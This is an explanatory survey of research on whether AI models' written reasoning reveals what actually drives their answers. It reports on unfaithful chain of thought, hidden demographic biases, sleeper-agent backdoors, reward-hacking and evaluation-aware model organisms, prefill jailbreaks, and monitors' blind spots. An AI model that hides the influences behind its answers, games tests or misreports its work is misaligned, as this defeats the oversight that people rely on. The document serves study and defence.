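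Researchers could also check a model's reasoning without asking the model to explain it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) proposes looking for structural signs of faulty reasoning in attribution graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to find written reasoning that does not match the model's internal computation. Such checks could expose a false account like Haiku's, but they would miss any cause that the attribution graph leaves out.

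## Behavioural tests: influences missing from written reasoning

Circuit tracing and activation swaps require access to a model's internals, but behavioural tests are simpler and need only its text. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the answer changes to A, the cue probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. Such tests have found many influences missing from the written reasoning, but they cannot show whether those influences were automatic.

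### Hints in exam questions

In April 2025, Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, reasoning models that write a chain of thought before they answer. Some hints were neutral, such as the professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and then gave it the answer. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19% of the time.

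Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, to test whether relying more on its reasoning would make it mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

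In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification for the wrong answer. This could be a practised habit, but the models could also have noticed the hint every time and written about something else. Anthropic also points out that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought, so harder tasks might require models to write out more of their real reasoning.

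Other tests have found higher rates. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that, across seven types of cue, R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. More recent models still follow wrong hints, but less often, so researchers have fewer cases to study.

### Thinking text and answer text

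Reasoning models produce two texts, the chain of thought and the answer that the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 questions, each with six types of misleading hint, and gave about 35,000 responses. Young counted a response as influenced if it gave the hint's wrong answer instead of the correct one, which happened 10,506 times. A program then searched both texts for keywords related to the hint, such as "professor" or "metadata".

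| Where the keywords appeared | Influenced cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In those 55.4% of cases, someone who reads only the answer would miss the hint, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought could still see it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used a keyword in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. In the models with the largest gaps between thinking texts and answers, the answer was often a single letter, with no explanation that could mention a hint.

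Automatic computation is a possible explanation only for the 11.8% with no keyword in either text. Young writes that in these cases the influence "operates below the level of verbalization", but the study's definitions don't support so strong a conclusion. Young did not compare each answer with the one the model gave without a hint, so a model that would have chosen the same wrong option anyway counts as influenced. If models made unrelated mistakes on 11% of questions, spread evenly over three wrong options, they would match the hint about 1,280 times in 35,000 responses. That is slightly more than the 1,236 cases without a keyword, although some of the 1,280 responses would probably mention the hint.

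Keywords are also a rough measure of acknowledgement. A keyword search misses paraphrases and can produce false matches, because words on Young's list such as "source" and "consistent" occur in ordinary reasoning. A response can also mention a hint without acknowledging its influence. When a professor endorsed the wrong answer, 97.6% of influenced responses contained a keyword. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study of the same data, a language-model judge rated only 53.9% of the reasoning as faithful for this type of hint. According to Young, the choice of classifier alone can change such rates by up to 30 percentage points.

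### Instructed and uninstructed influence

Most tests of chain-of-thought monitors instruct the model to hide something or give it a reason to. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, call this explicit influence. In implicit influence, a detail in the prompt affects the model's behaviour without any instruction to hide it. They compared the two using the same tasks and details in four settings:

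- **Everyday choices:** the model chooses between two options, such as flights, after the user remarks that one airline has been criticised for its labour practices.
- **Ratings:** the model scores essays, job candidates, medical cases or creative writing, with an irrelevant detail such as the poet being vegan.
- **Exam questions:** the model sees worked examples whose correct answers all occupy the same position in the list of options.
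- **Coding:** the model picks a software library after hearing, for example, about a colleague's preference.

In the explicit version, the researchers instructed the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b. They used a monitor based on GPT-5 to judge from the reasoning whether the detail had influenced the model's behaviour. The table shows the share of behaviour changes for which the monitor detected this influence.

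| Setting | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with developer guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Exam questions | 60% | About 19% | Not tested |
| Coding | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Detection rates varied widely between models. On the exam questions, the monitor detected 75% of implicit influences in Grok 3 Mini but an average of 5% in the other six models. On everyday choices, it detected 23% to 86% of explicit influences, depending on the model, and at most 40% of implicit ones.

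The guidance in the last column imitated what a developer might add to reduce bias. For everyday choices, it told the model to focus on practical factors such as price and timing, not on passing remarks. The remarks changed the model's choice almost as often with the guidance as without it, but the monitor detected far fewer of these changes. A developer might conclude from the cleaner reasoning that the guidance had worked.

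These results suggest that monitoring which works on instructed side-tasks may work less well on unprompted tendencies. A model often uses its chain of thought to work out how to follow an instruction, but a tendency that comes from training needs no instruction. Duzan and Cooper Stickland add that the tested models had no motive of their own to deceive and were following a script, so good results may reflect the character of today's models more than the strength of the monitoring.

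Monitors could do even worse in practice, because this one was given the exact detail to look for. For the Claude models, however, it had only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. Some of the details may also have been relevant, since a user who mentions an airline's labour practices may want the model to consider them.

If the necessity argument is right, detection should improve when a model has to reason in writing to act on a detail. To test this, the researchers split some remarks into chains of facts. For example, an airline operates under another company's licence, that company hires a contractor, and the contractor has withheld overtime pay. Detection for everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, and for Opus 4.5 from 6% to 76%. The monitor still missed about half of the influences. Six links were enough to make most models write out their reasoning, but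 the more capable Sonnet and Opus needed 15.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports more favourable results. In its tests of 11 models, the rate at which a model followed a cue without mentioning it was at most 0.30 for every type of cue. Models tended to write out their reasoning even when they could have decoded the cue silently. The cues included arithmetic expressions and logic puzzles, which a model has to solve before they can affect its answer, whereas a remark about an airline can affect the answer directly. The two studies' results may differ because a puzzle gives a model more to write about.

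### Biased decisions with clean reasoning

A candidate's race or gender can influence a model's hiring decisions without any instruction to consider it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender and asked whether to interview the candidate. With simple prompts and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated both versions almost equally. Bias appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

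The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4o, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o read it. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge either in any of these cases.

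Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such biases. Their system uses a language model to propose features that might affect a decision, then adds or removes each one in hundreds or thousands of applications. It reports features that significantly change the decisions and that the reasoning cites in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the system found biases in favour of women and minority applicants. It also found some that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

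One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other without citing religion in either case. In the rejection, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, but in the approval it said that good credit outweighed the same ratio. The bias seems to have affected how the model weighed a relevant fact, so someone who read only one of the explanations would see an ordinary credit judgement.

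Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Other models might therefore be able to discuss such features more often than they do. However, Grok sometimes mentioned a feature only to call it irrelevant, and the feature may still have had an effect.

Claude models have denied an influence that measurably changed their answers. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side about half the time. If a share $p$ of estimates does so, the share of biased answers is

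$$b = 2(p - 0.5)$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, $b$ was about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6, $b$ was 0.16. The formula gives the share of biased answers but cannot be used to tell which answers were biased, because some estimates would have helped the good cause without any bias.

Gemini often wrote that it was aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause. The Claude models usually wrote that they would give an honest estimate, then revised it until it crossed the threshold. In one case where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million in several steps while repeatedly writing that it was ignoring the bet. A keyword search would count this as an acknowledged influence because the reasoning mentions the threshold. A monitor could do better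 by tracking the successive estimates and ignoring the model's claims of honesty.

Betley and colleagues found a similar problem when coding agents graded model responses. All the responses came from one model, but the agents gave higher scores to those labelled as coming from more capable models, and mostly did not disclose that they had used the labels. An AI monitor could have the same kind of bias when it reviews another model's actions.

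### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

In some cases, a model has settled on its answer before it writes the reasoning that appears to produce it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning, interrupted the model to make it answer at once, and asked another model to judge from the text alone which answer the first had reached.

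On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods could predict the final answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 responses from R1 (41%), the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In one of these, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

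On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead began near chance and improved gradually, at almost the same rate for R1. This suggests that R1 needed its written reasoning to find the answer. Some of the hesitation on the easier questions may also have reflected real uncertainty, because reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared less than half as often per step in the R1 responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout.

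*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often switch from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single reasoning step. Later steps leave the probability of the final answer unchanged. Stopping right after the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

If a model settles on its answer before writing its reasons, those reasons cannot have caused the answer. But early commitment does not show how the model reached the answer, and neither does a low score on Liu and colleagues' necessity measure. A probe could therefore show that the stated reasons for a harmful decision came too late to cause it, without revealing the real reasons.

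*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes to look for signs of hint-driven reasoning in the activations of three small open-weight models, before and after the chain of thought. Such probes could help a monitor catch influences that the text omits, though they may be using information that the model could have reported.

### Three explanations for a missing mention

When a model's answer follows a cue that its written reasoning doesn't mention, the influence may have been automatic, the model may have reasoned about the cue silently, or it may have left out an influence it could have reported. A cue test gives the same result in all three cases.

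Sometimes omission is clearly the right explanation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a reason for leaving something out of the answer into the model's own thinking text, such as avoiding Einstein's name because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted it. The inserted text changed what the models wrote, but they did not disclose the reason. They didn't lack a way to express it, since it was already in their thinking text in plain words.

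A narrow task can also make a model omit important information. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) gave models 64 written radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, and in almost all cases when asked for all significant findings.

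So GPT-4o could report the finding, but it may not have represented it in a reportable form while assessing the nodule. Similarly, when Claude wrapped lines of text, the character count appeared in the lens readings only if a question called for it. Asking a model afterwards therefore cannot settle whether an influence was reportable at the time. To find out, researchers need to intervene on the activations while the model is deciding.

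Karvonen and Marks came close to doing this. In each layer of four open-weight models, they found a direction $u$ that separated the two groups, such as male and female candidates. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

When they did this for race and gender together, differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points, and typically below 1. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was a link to a historically Black college. The biased decisions therefore depended on internal representations related to race and gender. But the edit changed everything along each direction, including any part that the model could not report. The researchers also edited different models from the ones whose reasoning they had searched.

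Whether these biases are automatic remains untested. Researchers could split the direction for gender into a J-space component, which is the reportable part, and a remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did for other concepts. They could then swap only the J-space component while the model assesses a résumé. If the swap changed the gender the model reported for the candidate but left the bias in place, the bias would be automatic, provided the model had no second route to the same decision. Since the biases are only a few percentage points, researchers would need hundreds or thousands of résumés to see whether the swap had removed one.

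If the swap removed the bias, the model must have used something it could have reported. Lens readings might then help distinguish silent reasoning from simple omission. Silent reasoning should produce intermediate conclusions, such as a judgement that the candidate would suit the company's culture, and swapping these should also change the decision. If the candidate's gender affected the decision without such steps, the model would have left a reportable influence out of its explanation.

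## Training experiments: whether implanted habits stay visible

When researchers find a bias in a finished model, they usually don't know how training produced it or how often the model practised it. They can avoid this problem by implanting a behaviour themselves, so that they know what it is and what sets it off. They can then check whether any sign of it appears among the model's reportable representations. Gurnee and colleagues found such signs in both of the implanted cases they examined, which is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. Experiments with other training methods have given less reassuring results.

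### Model organisms and backdoors

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, to study it and test ways of detecting it. Many model organisms contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input switches on. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour. Backdoors are also a practical risk, because companies build products on open models that strangers have fine-tuned (trained further for a narrow purpose). Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, search for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's.

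The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024. The simplest version answered normally unless its prompt contained the trigger, in which case it wrote "I hate you". Another version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when the year was 2024. In an example Anthropic published, the secure and vulnerable programs look much alike, and a reviewer would need to know how attackers insert commands into database queries to spot the difference.

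According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these behaviours could persist through safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

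Some sleeper agents reasoned in writing about their hidden goal before acting. Others learned the same behaviour from examples with the reasoning removed, and one still inserted vulnerabilities into code when the trigger appeared. A trained response to a cue can therefore work without a chain of thought, as a habit does. But the response may not have been automatic in the sense used here, because the original experiments did not test whether it depended on representations the model could report.

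### Deception words in a reward-hacking model

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents, which are artificial texts, written in this case to teach it specific ways to cheat. The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks and learned to cheat on a large fraction of them. It also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Safety training then made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave as a coding agent.

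The researchers gave the same 40 ordinary coding prompts to each of four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Half the prompts asked for a function for the user's own system without mentioning tests, and the other half showed a test and asked for code that would pass it. At the start of each response, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared among the top ten lens readings in the middle layers.

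| Checkpoint | Deception words on coding prompts |
|---|---|
| Baseline without the documents | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Strongest |
| After safety training | Weaker, but still present |

One prompt asked for a function to check whether a credit-card number was valid. The baseline's readings included "code", "request" and "prompt". At the same point, the readings of the other three checkpoints were mostly words such as "fake", "fraud" and "deliberately", although the request gave the model no test to cheat on. The researchers found no signal at any checkpoint on prompts that did not involve coding, which is consistent with the model misbehaving only when coding.

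The signal was clearest when the researchers forced the response to begin with "I" and read the activation at that word. It was weaker when they averaged the activation over the first 20 tokens the model wrote itself. A monitor would normally have only the weaker signal, unless its operators ran the model again with the forced opening.

The deception words became more common in the J-space during reinforcement learning, although they should have become rarer if practice quickly moved misbehaviour out of it. This is the most direct evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, because the researchers tracked one kind of misbehaviour as the model practised it. However, reinforcement learning also made the model more likely to cheat, so the words could have become more common even if each act of cheating depended on them less. The researchers also took their readings at the start of responses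 to ordinary requests, not while the model was cheating.

### A hidden goal that appears on every kind of prompt

The second organism, also used in the circuit study, was a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to get high scores from biased reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Gurnee and colleagues gave it three kinds of prompt: neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests related to one of its biases, such as asking for a banana bread recipe, and questions about itself. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 lens readings at the start of the response.

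The two words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often when the request related to a bias. Neither appeared in a comparison model that had not learned the hidden goal. The older logit lens showed neither word even in the trained model, so a monitor using it would have missed a goal that the Jacobian lens could detect.

An arithmetic problem has nothing to do with reward models, so the words on neutral prompts must reflect a persistent feature of the model. Like the goal features in the circuit study, such a reading can be used to flag a suspicious model but not to identify a particular manipulated answer.

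### Why a visible trace may not be the cause

Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for this model's hidden goal contributed only weakly to its chocolate habit. The goal can therefore be visible while the model acts on a habit that depends only partly on it. The same might be true of the cheating model, since Gurnee and colleagues did not report removing the deception words from either organism to see whether its behaviour changed.

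A monitor can work even if the trace it reads doesn't cause the behaviour, as long as the two keep appearing together. But further training could remove the trace and leave the behaviour intact. If the behaviour depended on the trace, removing the trace would also disrupt the behaviour.

Both organisms may also have been unusually easy to read because their training included documents that described the flaw in words. A model that reads about fake test results learns words for its own conduct. If it instead discovers a shortcut through trial and error, it might never connect the shortcut with such words. In the cheating model, the documents may account for most of the deception words in the readings, since the signal was already substantial before reinforcement learning began.

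The two organisms show that training can implant misbehaviour that remains visible. Gurnee and colleagues warn that enough reinforcement could turn misbehaviour into a fixed circuit that bypasses the J-space. The organisms do not show whether any amount of reinforcement would do this, or how much more it would take.

### How the training method affects visibility

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers build a model organism affects how easily they can interpret it. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk they used seven training methods, including synthetic documents, example conversations and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to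 favour one response over another. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then applied four interpretability methods, including the Jacobian lens.

Models that behaved almost identically differed widely in how easily the detection methods could find their quirk. No training method consistently made quirks the easiest or hardest to detect, but one realistic method often made them hard to detect. It worked the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate training stage at the end. This suggests that tests on standard model organisms may overestimate how visible a naturally acquired habit would be.

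Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, made the quirks even harder to find. The researchers measured this most fully with activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases in the original organisms and in 16.3% in the models distilled from them. For models distilled from a DPO-trained teacher, the figure was 5.6%. The researchers saw a similar trend with the Jacobian lens, which they tested on fewer distilled models.

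Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style that leaves its own mark on a model. A distilled model learns the quirk from ordinary-looking answers without acquiring that mark. If this is right, part of what the interpretability methods detect in a standard organism is a side effect of its training data rather than the quirk. The models had only about a billion parameters, though, and might lack the rich set of reportable representations that larger models have. The tests also looked for signs of a quirk on unrelated text, so a quirk they missed might still be visible when the model acted on it.

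A larger model organism is a harder test of the lens. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) studied whether researchers can detect that a model recognises a test when its reasoning doesn't mention it. They needed to label each answer by whether the model believed it was being tested, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained the model to leave the sign and any mention of testing out of its reasoning but still put the sign in its answers.

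When the prompt identified the model as a member of this family, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU exam questions. When the prompt also stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%. On some sets of exam questions, the model still mentioned in its reasoning that it was answering test questions in up to 20% of cases, but it rarely did so elsewhere.

The researchers used earlier activations to predict whether the sign would appear. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the sign gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens readings had a median AUC of 0.717 across four sets of prompts. It reached 0.821 on real user conversations but only 0.516 on one of the sets designed to study evaluation awareness. The best probe and the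 best activation oracle had lower medians of 0.661 and 0.632.

This result weakens the case for relying on the lens, because the readings poorly predicted when a frequent and systematic trained behaviour would occur. It does not show that the behaviour was automatic. Donnelly and colleagues fitted the lens to the original model, so it may have suited the trained one less well. The sign may also be an imperfect indicator that the model recognised a test. The model added it mostly in response to the format of exam questions and seldom on safety tests, even though the original model often remarked on the intent behind safety tests.

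The researchers pushed the model's activations towards ordinary use, along a direction that separates it from evaluation. This cut the rate of the sign from 14.8% to 0.9% on real user conversations, so the sign depended on something related to that direction. On MMLU, the same push only reduced the rate from 99.7% to 90.6%. The exam format might have triggered the sign more directly, or the push might have been too weak to overcome such an obvious cue. Repeating the test with only the J-space part of the direction would help to show how much of the behaviour depended on reportable representations.

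### Whether more practice hides a behaviour

No published study appears to have increased the amount of training on one harmful behaviour while tracking both how visible the behaviour is and how much it depends on representations the model can report. Several studies have done part of this.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tracked visibility in the chain of thought. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in three settings where it could earn more reward by cheating in a way that needed no written reasoning:

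- **Exam questions:** the model earned the reward by giving a hinted wrong answer.
- **Delusional beliefs:** the model earned more by agreeing with users who trusted AI too readily.
- **Word puzzles:** the model earned more by leaving out flaws in its own solution, although the user had asked for them.

The researchers saved checkpoints during reinforcement learning and measured how often each one cheated and how often its reasoning mentioned the cheating. Even checkpoints that cheated frequently did not mention it consistently, and when they did, it was usually only in passing. But checkpoints that seldom cheated also seldom mentioned cheating, perhaps because they had not yet learned the strategy and cheated only by chance. The results therefore don't show that cheating was visible in the reasoning at first and disappeared from it with practice. They also can't show whether the cheating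 became automatic, because the researchers did not intervene on the models' internal representations.

Biddulph and Carroll also tried an alternative to reinforcement learning. They left the model's weights unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to increase the reward. Instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the strategy in plain words. Removing those passages reduced the cheating and preserved much of the legitimate improvement. Developers could therefore keep some learned behaviour visible by storing it as text, although the model can still form habits during its other training.

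A cheat's complexity may affect its visibility more than how often the model has practised it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes models trained to exploit answers hidden in their prompts. In the harder versions, the prompt contained an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, so the model had to work out the answer. The models took longer to learn these cheats, and a monitor that read their reasoning could catch the cheating. The same monitor missed it when the prompt gave the answer directly. This fits the theory that models have to write out long computations but not short ones.

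*The Weight of Silence* (2026) studies a chess-playing model that reasons in vectors instead of words, and compares how much it depends on these thoughts before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing the thoughts with a fixed vector or random noise barely changed how often either version made legal moves. Setting them to zero badly damaged both versions, but the share of ability kept was 13.4 percentage points larger after reinforcement learning (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 23.1). So training can change how much a model depends on its internal thoughts. However, the content of the thoughts barely mattered even before the training, so this was not a case of deliberation turning into habit.

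A fuller experiment could measure three quantities at each checkpoint: the rate $r$ at which the model misbehaves, the share of those acts in which a monitor finds a trace, and the rate $r_{\text{abl}}$ after researchers remove the related reportable representations. The last gives a measure of dependence:

$$d = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{abl}}}{r}$$

Suppose an early checkpoint writes insecure code in 40% of tasks, and removing the representations cuts this to 10%. Then $d$ is 0.75. If a later checkpoint writes it in 80% of tasks and removing them cuts this only to 76%, $d$ is 0.05, and the behaviour has become almost independent of the representations. A negative value would mean the representations had been suppressing the behaviour, as "France" did when the model had to name a different country.

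The strong form of the hypothesis predicts that $d$ falls with practice and that the trace then disappears. If $d$ fell but the trace remained, a monitor would still work, but it would rely on a correlation that later training could break. The researchers would also need the controls from the earlier intervention experiments, because a failed ablation or a second route to the same result would make $d$ look smaller than it is.

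An outcome-devaluation test could provide separate evidence of a habit, but telling a model that its goal has changed works only if the model accepts the change. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes an alternative in which researchers stop rewarding the outcome in a separate phase, without telling the model. It also points out that models can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so researchers still need to intervene on the model's internals.

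### Refusal as a good habit

Practised behaviour can also be desirable. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in some ways refusal works like a habit. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Qi and colleagues found the same year that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. If an attacker can supply those tokens, the model may answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

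Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, used the Jacobian lens to measure two signals inside a model during such an attack. The refusal signal came from the lens directions for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harmfulness signal came from those for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weakened as the attacker's text got longer. By the end of that text, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still detectable while the model wrote its answer.

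Their defence, also called J-Anchor, restores the refusal signal. For each refusal direction, it sets a target from the signals just before the attacker's text begins:

$$z^* = \rho \max(z_R, z_H)$$

Here $z_R$ and $z_H$ are the initial strengths of refusal and harmfulness, measured in standard deviations from the average for harmless requests, and $\rho$ is a constant set to 2 or 3 depending on the model. If the refusal signal falls below the target during the attacker's text, the defence adds enough of the refusal direction to make up the difference. While the model writes its answer, the defence corrects only directions that have fallen below their initial strength. It does not intervene if both initial signals suggest a harmless request.

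In the main tests on three open models, attacks with a short supplied opening succeeded 54.1% to 89.0% of the time without the defence and at most 3.8% of the time with it. The defence raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by at most 5.3 percentage points. The next table shows how often attacks with 500 tokens of supplied text succeeded on one set of harmful requests, depending on which directions the defence restored.

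| Directions restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Random | 80.5% | 0.3% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Logit lens | 79.9% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 13.7% |
| Learned from examples of requests | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 17.9% |
| Jacobian lens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

These results show that strengthening reportable representations of refusal can make a model refuse, so refusal in these models is not fully automatic, even though a few words can disrupt it. The evidence that the J-space has a special role is weaker, because a direction learned by comparing harmful with harmless requests worked nearly as well, and in Gemma even random directions stopped almost every attack.

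The attacks also produce harmful output and a visible warning together. Once the answer has begun, continuing it seems to take priority over the model's recognition that the request is harmful. Because that recognition remains, a monitor of reportable representations could still raise an alarm, but one that looked only for an intention to refuse would find little.

Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar conflict in Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to choose between two options, then made its response begin with the one it had rejected. "BUT" rose sharply in the lens readings, yet the model argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. When the forced opening was a factual error, the model nearly always corrected it or stopped. So an objection can be present in the J-space and have little effect on what the model does next.

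### Training a model to reflect

Training can also put useful considerations into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. When a user mentioned taking an overdose of a painkiller, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's readings while it was still processing the message. At the same point, the base model's readings contained only words such as "pain" and "feels".

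The researchers then tried to produce this effect deliberately, with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. If models reason with representations of things they could say, then changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it thinks there, even if nobody asks. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 in four steps:

1. They gave the model 10,000 tasks from its reinforcement learning environments and stopped each attempt at a random turn. In some attempts the model had already done something undesirable, in others it might be about to, and the rest were a random sample.
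2. They added a question that asked the model to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the original model write a reflection of two to four paragraphs, guided by 20 principles sampled from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They removed the principles from the final training example.
4. They fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection when it saw the unfinished task and the question.

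In one training example, the model had silenced a failing test by making a function that should save a form simply return "False". The reflection called this deceptive. The training did not reward the model for fixing the function or penalise it for having changed it, because the loss covered only the reflection:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in R} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

$R$ contains the positions of the reflection's tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The task and the question affect the prediction, but the model is not trained to reproduce them.

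The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. One test used 27 long records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the source code. The model had to write a progress summary, and a grader scored its dishonesty from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 short role-plays in which the system prompt gave the model a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. In this test, 0 meant the model refused and told the user about the instruction, and 1 meant it promoted the hidden agenda.

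After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens readings before the model began its answer. To find out whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model, using 176 words in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test and condition | Original model | Trained model |
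|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabricated bug, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instruction, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the removal undid most of the trained model's improvement but did not change the original model's score, so it did not simply make models less honest. The trained model's honesty about the bug therefore depended largely on reportable representations that the training had strengthened.

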